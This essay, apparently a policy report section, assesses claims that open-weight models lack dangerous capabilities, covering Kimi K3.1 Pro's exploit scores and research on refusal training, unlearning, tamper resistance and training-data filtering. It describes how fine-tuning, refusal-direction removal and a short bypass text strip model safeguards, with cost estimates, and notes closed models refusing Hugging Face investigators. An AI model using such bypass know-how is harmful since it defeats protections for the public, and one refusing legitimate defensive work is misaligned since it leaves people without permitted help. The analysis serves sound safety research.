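An incident that same month supports part of this argument. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help reconstruct the attack. The models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, the staff ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers to analyze more than 17,000 log events. The incident shows that open weights can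 help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on the website of Anthropic, which had not signed the letter. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. But he rejected the letter's view that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". According to Help Net Security, he was thinking of cases where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, and he wanted rigorous testing before release to settle whether open models raise risk. He added that the testing would have to be global and include China. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

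Amodei's condition for calling open models a public good is that they lack dangerous capabilities. As worded, the condition doesn't compare the models with other tools, but "dangerous" still has to be defined, and the definition could reintroduce that comparison.

Testing a model before release would settle only part of this disagreement. A model with a high exploit score can help a defender test a program for weaknesses, but it can also help an attacker break in. Who benefits more depends on how fast defenders repair their software, which no test of the model can measure. The framework allows for this by including society's resilience in its risk thresholds, so the same model may be acceptable at one time and too dangerous at another. A supplier should therefore separate the claim that its model adds no capability, which a tester can check, from the forecast that the release will do more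 good than harm.

### What is already available

A marginal claim depends on what counts as already available. Suppliers of open-weight models often compare them with the best closed models, but the owner of a closed model can cut an attacker off. An open model that matches a closed one gives attackers the same capability without that obstacle, which may be a large addition.

Other downloadable models make a fairer comparison, and attackers do use them. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who say hackers used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. The framework, however, compares open models with closed ones. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them, so the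 most capable downloadable model might get only a light check.

Another weakness of marginal claims is that small increases accumulate. Suppose a rule lets each new open model beat the best existing one by up to three points on some test. After ten releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher even if every supplier followed the rule. The framework warns that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and asks developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

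A supplier can guard against this by comparing each new model with a baseline from a fixed date, such as what anyone could download on 1 January 2026. Every later claim then reflects the total increase since that date. The supplier can also add an absolute limit that applies whatever other companies release.

### Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The licence allows users to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities during training, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the skill to security material that happened to be in the general mid-training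 data, and to some security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, xdev-bench-hard. The tasks use recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's normal protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code the model chooses. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3%.

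Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Even that sixth is uncertain, because the test seems to be very small. Moonshot's table and Constantin's article give five scores on it: 33.3%, 57.1%, 81.0%, 85.7% and 90.5%. These match solving 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. If the test does have 21 tasks, the model solved only two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 between K3 and K3.1 Pro is much too large to be chance.

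The Indian Express quotes Moonshot's aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this amounts to a marginal claim, because it compares the model with the best that exists. Maier reports a more specific version of the claim, that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been available for at least three months.

Moonshot's table supports the general claim. K3.1 Pro scores 74.7% on ExploitBench, below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (83.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (91.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (100%). All three also beat it on ExploitGym. But the rule will do little to restrict later releases, because once GPT-6 Astra has been public for three months, an open model could score 99% on ExploitBench and still be behind it. The rule has already allowed a large step in only about three months, the time between Moonshot's release of K3's weights and its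 release of K3.1 Pro's.

How K3.1 Pro compares with other open models depends on the test. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher on xdev-bench-hard, at 85.7%, but the gap would be only one task out of 21. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on cybersecurity tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator. If that result is right, K3.1 Pro did increase the cybersecurity capability that anyone could download, even though it stayed behind the closed models.

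The table below compares Moonshot's claim with the parts of a testable one, going by Maier's account of the announcement and the published scores.

| Part of the claim | What Moonshot has given | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Writing exploits for known flaws, with the source code and a hint | Finding flaws without a hint, and attacking whole networks |
| Level of success | 81.0% within three attempts | The number of tasks and a margin of error |
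| Who is trying | Moonshot's own testers | The tier of attacker that the claim covers |
| Permitted changes | None, since Moonshot tested the model as released | Results after fine-tuning and other tampering |
| Budget, data and tools | Three attempts at the model's highest reasoning setting | The computing and data needed to restore the lost skill |
| Comparison | Closed models that have been public for at least three months | The names of those models, and a comparison with open ones |
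| End date | None | A date, or an event such as a better fine-tuning method, after which to test again |

The published results support a statement about the past: Moonshot's testers, using the released model without changing its weights, got working exploits for 81.0% of the tasks in xdev-bench-hard within three attempts each. Rewritten as an assurance about an open-weight model, with the missing parts in italics, Moonshot's claim would read:

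> Until *a stated date*, a professional team with *a stated amount of computing*, free to fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro on *stated data* and use *stated tools*, will not get Kimi to solve more tasks in *a named exploit test* within three attempts than *a named model already available on 4 November 2026* solves for the same team.

Outsiders have tested the model since the weights came out, but their results don't show how much work it would take to restore what Moonshot removed. Artificial Analysis measured the model's cyber skills and, Colville writes, noted that it did not refuse any questions on safety grounds. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model almost always refused direct requests for help with an attack, but that a short piece of standard text could get around nearly all of those refusals. No fine-tuning test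 to measure the work of restoring the removed capability appears to have come out by early December 2026.

This gap matters more because of the base model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. The removal therefore applied to what Moonshot added, and what K3 had already learned about security probably remains. Someone restoring the lost skill would start from a model that already solves about four-fifths of the tasks.

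Other companies now make similar claims. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. If each company measures its reduction on a private test, buyers and officials will be unable to compare the results.

Moonshot could supply the most important missing figure itself. It has the data it removed and the version that scored 90.5%, so it could fine-tune the released model on that data and record how much computing it takes to match that version's performance. It would need a much larger test to tell when the two matched.

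## Capabilities suppressed after training

A poor test score doesn't show whether a system lacks a capability or has had it suppressed. The supplier knows, so anyone weighing its claim that the capability is absent should first ask how the supplier withheld it. The answer gives a rough idea, before anyone runs a test, of how hard the capability would be to restore.

The supplier should state which method it used, at what stage of training it applied it, and whether anyone outside the company has tried to undo the suppression. A supplier that mentions only "safety training" probably means that it trained the system to refuse dangerous requests.

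According to Casper and colleagues, a model acquires most of its core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. Researchers have found this knowledge hard to remove or change afterwards, so the stage at which a developer tries to suppress a capability matters.

### Refusal training

To teach a model to refuse, a developer collects harmful requests and pairs each one with a refusal. Training then makes the refusal more probable and, in many versions, makes a harmful answer to the same request less probable. This procedure does not reward the model for losing the knowledge behind the harmful answer. A model that turns down questions about nerve agents has to recognise them, so some knowledge of the subject helps it refuse.

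A very small change inside a model can remove most of its refusals. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction among the model's internal values. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) build on this finding in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. When they removed that direction from an ordinary Llama chat model, it lost most of its refusals, but its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 68% to 67%.

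*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that about ten harmful fine-tuning examples were enough to undo refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. After training on a hundred, the model again produced harmful outputs that OpenAI had published to show what its safety training prevented. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model chemistry or hacking, so the fine-tuning must have made available abilities that the model already had.

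Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could cause this without noticing.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a representative method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and a test to measure its success. The test, Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without revealing it.

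RMU works on a model's internal values, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next as it reads a text. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on two sets of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject and the retain set covers ordinary ones. In the first published version, which the researchers called CUT, training minimises

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss,

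where

forget loss = average of ‖new(*x*) − (old(*x*) + *c* · *h*)‖² over the texts *x* in the forget set,

retain loss = average of ‖new(*x*) − old(*x*)‖² over the texts *x* in the retain set.

old(*x*) stands for the internal values at one chosen layer of the frozen model when it reads *x*, and new(*x*) for the values at the same layer of the copy being trained. The double bars and the square measure how far apart two sets of values are. The forget loss is small when the new model's values on dangerous text have moved from the old ones in the direction *h*, by an amount that depends on *c*. The retain loss is small when the values on ordinary text have barely changed. *α* sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss.

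To find *h*, the researchers told the original model that it was a novice at a subject such as penetration testing, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the expert values from the novice ones. The final version, RMU, instead pushes the values on dangerous text towards a random direction. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises this kind of disturbance as unstructured because it ignores what the values encode. Both methods give the later layers values that they can't use properly, so the model answers badly.

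The first version lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's general-knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. To look for hidden knowledge, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answers from the model's internal values at every layer. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that the method did more than hide the information superficially.

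In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used RMU, an unlearning method, to lower Llama-3-8B's biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2%. They then ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks on the model, after which its average score was 64.9%. On average, fine-tuning restored 33.7 of the 39.3 percentage points that unlearning had removed, or 86%.

This result alone doesn't prove that the knowledge had stayed in the model, because a model that trains on biology may learn the answers again. Training on unrelated material can separate the two explanations. If the new text doesn't contain the answers and the model can give them afterwards, it must have had them all along. Kuo and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to break a safeguard, including two on unlearning, by Łucki and colleagues (2024) and Deeb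 and Roger (2024). Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, cite the same two for the view that such methods obscure a harmful capability without removing the underlying information.

That view fits how little the method changes. *The WMDP Benchmark* adjusted only three adjacent layers and left the weights in all the others exactly as pretraining had set them. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that nobody can interpret what RMU has done to the weights, so the changes are also hard to check by inspection.

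Rosati and colleagues used a deliberately simple model to prove that the amount of information someone can read from a model's output at release doesn't determine how quickly the model can relearn a suppressed ability. A better probe would therefore not settle the matter. The lower part of their model turns each question into useful features, and the last layer turns those features into an output. If a developer resets the last layer so that it gives the same output for every question, no analysis of the output can reveal anything about the right answer. But the useful features remain in the lower part, and in one version of the example a single step of fine-tuning restores the ability.

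### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to solve this problem by rehearsing the attack. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. It then searches for weights *θ* that minimise

*a* × average of *T*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* × *R*(*θ*).

In the first term, attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and the average is over a collection of such attacks. *T* is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is still harmless. *R* is the retain loss, which rises when the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or when its internal values on that text drift from those of the starting model. The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

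Training uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer simulates an attack by copying the current model and fine-tuning the copy towards the dangerous subject for 64 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. In the outer loop, the developer measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, calculates a change to the weights that would make it less harmful, and applies that change to the original model. The developer then discards the copy and repeats the process with a new attack, for a total of 750 rounds.

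Ideally, the outer loop would trace how a small change to the original weights carries through all 64 steps of the attack. That may not be feasible, so TAR instead calculates the weight change that would help at the end of the attack and applies it to the original weights.

The choice of *T* mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose a *T* that rewarded a high error for the attacker, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the error at later steps stayed low. An attacker who kept going would have succeeded. The researchers got a better result by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its guesses about the next word as evenly as possible. This held for all 64 steps of the simulated attack, but a real attacker could continue for longer.

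In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, which mostly ran for 500 steps, TAR was effective at suppressing dangerous knowledge. The average biosecurity score after the 26 attacks was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. They acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning unlike the rehearsed ones still worked. A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

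A method called SEAM is instead meant to make a successful attack useless. For any text, one can calculate which direction to move the weights to make the model better at producing it. SEAM trains the model until the directions for harmful and ordinary answers are as close to opposite as possible. Each step towards harmful answers should then make the model worse at everything else, until it is too damaged to use.

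### Results when outsiders test

A review by Casper and colleagues found that fine-tuning has consistently undone the best ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in other researchers' tests, the best methods lasted only several hundred steps. A step usually uses several examples, so the gap between these figures is somewhat smaller than it looks. But even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

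Part of the difference comes from how developers test. Most choose one attack in advance and show that their model withstands it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Qi and colleagues repeated the original tests of TAR and another method, RepNoise, with small variations. Some were as slight as a different random seed, which changes only the chance elements of training. The variations overturned the original conclusions.

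Later tests of TAR found that it helped a little, at a high price:

| Tester | Measure after fine-tuning attacks | Without TAR | With TAR | General knowledge before attacks, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed it | Biosecurity questions answered correctly | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Worst harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | about 45% and 18% |
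| Kuo and colleagues | Harmful requests that succeeded | 76.6% | 50.4% | 68.0% and 47.4% |

The rows use different tests, so figures can be compared only within a row. The two outside teams measured willingness to answer harmful requests, where TAR's protection was weak from the start, so their results don't refute the 35.2% on biosecurity. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own copy of TAR with a shorter inner loop, of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, which may have weakened it. Hossain and colleagues used the weights TAR's developers published.

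The last column shows a more serious problem for a supplier. TAR lowered the model's general-knowledge score by between about a fifth and three-fifths, though Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the drop they saw to answers in the wrong format. Few companies would release a model this damaged. The damage also makes the safety results harder to interpret, because a model that gets worse at most subjects will probably get worse at biosecurity too.

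In May 2026 two teams published tests of a wider range of defences. One team, Kuo and colleagues, tested TAR, SEAM and three others on the same Llama model. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 73.4% of the time on the SEAM model, slightly less than the 76.6% on the model with no added defence. Success rates for the other three ranged from 56.8% to 75.8%. Simple attacks without fine-tuning also often got past TAR and SEAM. Kuo and colleagues conclude that these defences improve a model's ordinary behaviour but leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place.

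Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when the attacker trains for longer. They surveyed fifteen defences, including TAR and SEAM, and tested six others on four open-weight models against three variants of the same attack, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions.

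The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, with an average rise of 0.372. In most runs, the rise came within the first third of the attack, at about the same point as in an undefended model. On Llama-3.1, under the most aggressive variant, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. After three passes through the harmful examples, defended models were about as harmful as undefended ones, whichever defence the developer had used.

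One combination did hold, with a defence called VAA keeping the Zephyr model's score at or below 0.069 throughout. But this model was much less capable than the ordinary Zephyr even before the attack, scoring 0.425 on general tests against 0.664, and Zloczower and colleagues don't know whether it would have survived a longer attack. In some other runs, the model became more harmful but also lost much of its general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

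The study used a single set of harmful examples and ran each attack only once, so the exact figures could shift, but its explanation for the pattern seems sound. The developer must choose a defence before release, and each defence protects against only limited attacks, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights. The attacker decides how long to train after seeing the finished model.

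The same weakness appears in many models. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, and searched for the most damaging version of each of nine attacks. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. All 21 were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but in a separate preliminary experiment, two models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with.

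### Modified copies in circulation

In May 2026, the Financial Times investigated the trade in modified models in an article that The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Its reporters used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models since 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. The creator also reported removing the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

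Except for the reporters' own test, these figures come from the tool's maker, who has some reason to want them to look impressive. The number of downloads is also not the number of users, since one person or automated program can download a model many times. But the number of models is plausible, given that CBS News found more than 8,000 on Hugging Face.

Google told the newspaper that the technique is a known challenge for all open models, and that its own models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release, and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Neither company claimed that the refusals would survive the technique. If they don't, the safety of a release depends on what the model can do without them.

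People who work on tamper resistance reasonably reply that a safeguard can be useful without stopping everyone. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not use a significant fraction of the computing needed to train the model, since someone with that much could train a model without safeguards. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes locking a small part of the weights that matters most for safety, relies on a similar argument. On this view, the aim is to prevent unskilled users from tampering with the model, so a government laboratory's ability to defeat the safeguard is not a fair objection to it.

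But these methods have withstood only attackers with far fewer resources than it takes to train a leading model. Someone with $10,000 can't train one, but can pay for far more fine-tuning than outside testers have needed to break these defences.

The reply also does not account for the sharing of modified copies. If the account of Gemma 4 is right, its refusals stopped unskilled users for at most 90 minutes. A defence that took ten times as much fine-tuning to break would lengthen the first attacker's work from minutes to perhaps a few hours, but everyone else could still download the modified model without doing any fine-tuning themselves.

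This objection is strongest for refusals, because the figures in the Financial Times don't measure how often people restore unlearned knowledge and publish the result. If restoring it took rare data or months of expert work, that might well keep a capability out of circulation, but the methods outsiders have tested so far don't make restoring it nearly that hard.

The case for tamper resistance is stronger when users aren't trying to remove a model's safeguards. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples, which is closer to what might happen by accident. With a defence called Booster tuned against this attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score afterwards was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Neither of the two defences they tuned this way kept any model's score below 0.82 against a full-strength attack. A supplier could honestly offer such a defence to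 customers who want to fine-tune a model without losing its refusals, but could not use it to justify a claim that the model lacks the capability.

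## Capabilities left out of the training data

Fine-tuning undoes safety training quickly because the model still has most of what it learned before that training. If the model never learned a subject, fine-tuning has to teach it that subject. A subject such as virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and a model can learn a fact only from text that states or implies it.

Restoring the subject should still take far less work than training a new model. A model trained without papers about viruses has learned English, chemistry and general biology, so whoever fine-tunes it only has to supply the missing part. To find out how much work that takes, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on all of their data and some on the same data with one subject removed.

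### Training with and without the subject

The researchers used a two-stage filter to remove the biology covered by the WMDP test, the harmless proxy for knowledge about bioweapons. In the first stage, a program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 biology papers. This search takes little computing, and about 92% of the documents in the main stage of training contained too few of the terms to need a closer look. In the second stage, a small language model estimates the probability that each remaining document belongs to the unwanted subject, and the filter keeps the document only if that probability is below about 1%. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

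The filter had two main versions. The strong version skipped the second check and removed every document with two or more of the terms. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which used more scientific and instructional text. The weak version filtered the main stage the same way but added the second check in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. All the models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice.

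The WMDP questions are easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
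| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. When the prompt listed all the options, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, either because they retained some knowledge or because the options gave clues. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with. By comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but was trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model while leaving the rest almost intact. It doesn't show how well filtering would work on a model that would otherwise have expert knowledge.

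### Trying to put the subject back

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method, used after training, scrambles a model's internal values when the model reads dangerous text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. This is the best evidence in the study that the knowledge was absent, because training on unrelated text can revive hidden knowledge but can't supply missing facts.

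To simulate an attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 24,453 papers on the unwanted subject, going through them twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as the models with only post-training safeguards. None of the ten earlier studies they compared with their own had gone beyond 3,000 steps. But the researchers chose to end the attack at 10,000 steps, and they acknowledge that a few thousand more would cost an attacker very little.

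They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding biology texts that a language model had rewritten to be false. This made the filtered models slightly slower to relearn the subject on one test, but it often raised their scores on other tests.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into giving harmful answers than an unfiltered model. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model can learn to be rude or to comply with a harmful request without seeing any particular document.

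### What 300 million tokens cost

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token: two to run the model and four to work out the adjustments. For a model with 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens, that makes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A modern data-centre chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about 31,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours. That speed is below the average of 5.6 × 10¹⁴ for the chips O'Brien and colleagues used to train their models. Their actual attack took longer, about 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two chips), probably because a small fine-tuning run uses the chips less efficiently.

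Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs about $26 by the calculation and about $100 by the measured time. An attacker who needed several tries to find good settings might spend a few hundred dollars. Casper and colleagues' estimate that such tampering may cost tens of dollars is therefore about right, but finishing in minutes, as they also suggest, would take dozens of chips. Originally training the model took about 15,600 chip-hours, more than 400 times as many as the attack.

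The cost grows with the size of the model. A model with a hundred times as many weights, all active for every token, would need about 860 chip-hours. At the same price, that would be $2,600, which would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group.

So if filtering makes a capability expensive to restore, most of the expense must come from the data. O'Brien and colleagues thought this likely. The WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and they inferred that collecting good fine-tuning data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Casper and O'Brien, who led that study, were less confident in a later paper with colleagues, where they called it unclear whether the need for data is a meaningful barrier.

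The doubt seems justified, because the $200,000 also paid for thousands of test questions and for work on chemistry and computer security, none of which an attacker would need. The 24,453 papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and the money spent on them paid for the judgement of people who knew which ones mattered.

A filter can remove only text that the developer had. If the developer collected that text from the public web, other people can collect it too, and their main difficulty is finding the relevant few per cent. Software written to delete such documents could be used to gather them instead. O'Brien and colleagues published their filter's code but withheld the documents it had removed, as a precaution.

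The data is a stronger barrier when the developer trained on private or licensed material, such as unpublished laboratory records. Some of the knowledge needed for a weapon was never written down, but this doesn't make filtering more durable, because an unfiltered model wouldn't have learned it either.

### Why the estimates differ so much

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered single words as well as whole documents. A document filter that finds one medical paragraph in a long article must either delete the whole article or leave the paragraph in. Their token filter replaces the medical words with a placeholder and keeps the rest.

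With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models. But when they fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, while undoing token filtering took 13 times as many. A crude filter can thus be only slightly harder to undo than suppression.

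*DETER* gives a far lower figure for the fine-tuning itself. A model with about a billion weights, trained without medical documents, matched an unfiltered model at predicting PubMed text after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of it. That is about as much text as one novel, and about 3,000 times less than the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood. Fine-tuning on that much text would take less than two seconds on the chip in the calculation above. Document filtering was also no harder to undo in the study's larger models, since the smallest, with 113 million weights, needed 130,000 tokens.

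The two figures measure different things. *DETER* counts the capability as restored when the model predicts held-out medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, so a filtered model fine-tuned on PubMed could partly catch up by learning the style and vocabulary of research papers. It might still know much less medicine. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which are closer to what an attacker would care about, but they too test only recall.

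*DETER* also tests a way to make filtering harder to undo. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The billion-weight model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its performance on other subjects suffered little. The gain was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work even better in larger ones. Still, processing 2.09 million tokens would take the same chip only about half a minute.

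### Handing the model the missing text

Without fine-tuning a model, a user can still give it facts by pasting a document into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of papers on the unwanted subject. Models trained on filtered data did well when they saw the relevant abstract along with the question. Circuit breaking was a better defense here, because it interferes with how the model handles dangerous text wherever the text comes from. The researchers therefore recommend combining it with filtering, but no combination they tried stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

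This is a serious gap in any assurance that the capability is absent, since looking up a document is easy. How much it helps an attacker is less clear. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. Their test can't show how much the model adds, because they asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. It measures whether a model can find an answer on a page, not whether it can plan an experiment, notice a mistake in a protocol or combine twenty papers that disagree.

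People who know a subject are better at searching for answers in it than people who don't, and the same may be true of models. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had directly tested this in large models when they wrote. If it is true, filtering the training data leaves an attacker with a worse assistant, even if that assistant can search documents on the missing subject. This disadvantage probably shrinks as models get better at learning from long documents.

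Rathi and Radford see an advantage in making the model look things up. A model that lacks background knowledge has to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives a monitoring program more to detect. But this helps only a company that runs the model on its own computers.

### What filters remove and what they miss

Even the more careful version of the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removed many harmless documents. Their examples include an encyclopedia article about a 2020 basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about making a program harder to reverse-engineer. In a test on labelled documents that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents on the unwanted subject, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Filtering barely changed the model's scores on general tests. A hospital or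 a vaccine laboratory might notice a larger effect, since the removed text was mostly about biology and medicine.

A developer can set the filter to remove less, but then more of the unwanted subject gets through, and a small amount can matter. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some of the words in their training text and found that even a small increase in errors made token filtering much less effective. They also note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional French sentences in some of the English documents it was trained on.

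Larger models generally learn more from each example, so the same leak could teach them more. They may also infer facts that no single document contains. A model trained on texts about a disease, the chemistry of a drug and the side effects of similar drugs may be able to predict how the drug would affect a patient. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data, and they consider it an open question whether dangerous capabilities could arise in this way from filtered text. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse in much larger ones.

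A developer may discover only after a long training run that a filter has failed. Fixing it means starting the run again, so the developer has a strong reason to accept a disappointing result. Outsiders can seldom judge how well a filter worked, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. Casper and colleagues cite a report that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

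Computer security is harder to filter than virology. Most users of a language model never need to know how a virus spreads between ferrets, so a developer can leave that out and still have a useful product. But programming is one of the main things people use these models for, and a good programmer has to know how software fails. A report that explains a flaw shows defenders what to repair and attackers what to exploit, often in the same sentence. The model learns much of what an attacker needs from such reports, but if the developer removes them, it will write less secure code.

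Casper and colleagues also leave open whether filtering can separate the two. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its new hacking skill after Moonshot removed the security data, which suggests that much of that skill comes from general programming ability. If so, removing such data takes away only a small part of the skill, which could be restored with few resources.

### Models trained on DNA and proteins

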